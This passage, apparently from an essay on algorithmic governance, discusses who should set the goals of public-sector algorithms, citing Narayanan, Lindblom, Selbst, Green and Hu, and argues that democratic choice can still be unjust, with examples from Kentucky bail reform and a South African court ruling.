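Somebody has to decide which errors matter most, and it is often whoever builds the model. Traditionally, Narayanan explains, officials rarely state their values in advance. They compare a few specific policies and discover what they value by choosing between them, as the political scientist Charles Lindblom observed in 1959. But an algorithm needs an explicit goal before anyone can train it, and if officials don't supply one, engineers may pick whatever is easiest to program. Narayanan says that using algorithms to allocate donated organs favoured maximising benefit over other moral considerations, with little public debate.

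He therefore wants researchers to study how to design "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning institutions in which people and software share the work of setting goals, making policy and deciding cases. Officials might compare the practical effects of several models before committing to a goal, and publish the goal in terms the public can understand.

Selbst and colleagues argue that writing one definition of fairness into software without an open process takes sides in a political dispute. Green and Hu also call for democratic deliberation. Green wants the public to decide whether to use an algorithm at all and which metric it should meet, with a significant voice for disadvantaged communities. Narayanan thinks that a criterion the public rejects will meet fierce resistance, however good the philosophical argument for it, and that scholars who want more redistribution should try to change public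 opinion.

This argument is convincing on questions of how much to spend or how to weigh one kind of error against another, because engineers have no special authority over them. But a democratic choice can still be unjust. The bail recommendations originated with Kentucky's legislature, and elected judges decided whether to follow them, yet Black defendants gained about half as much as white defendants. Voters who will never apply for a benefit may accept errors that affect people who do. If a claimant is owed an explanation and a chance to correct a mistake, a majority's preference for a cheaper system doesn't remove that obligation. Courts can enforce some of these limits, as South Africa's High Court did when it struck down the rule against new evidence on appeal.
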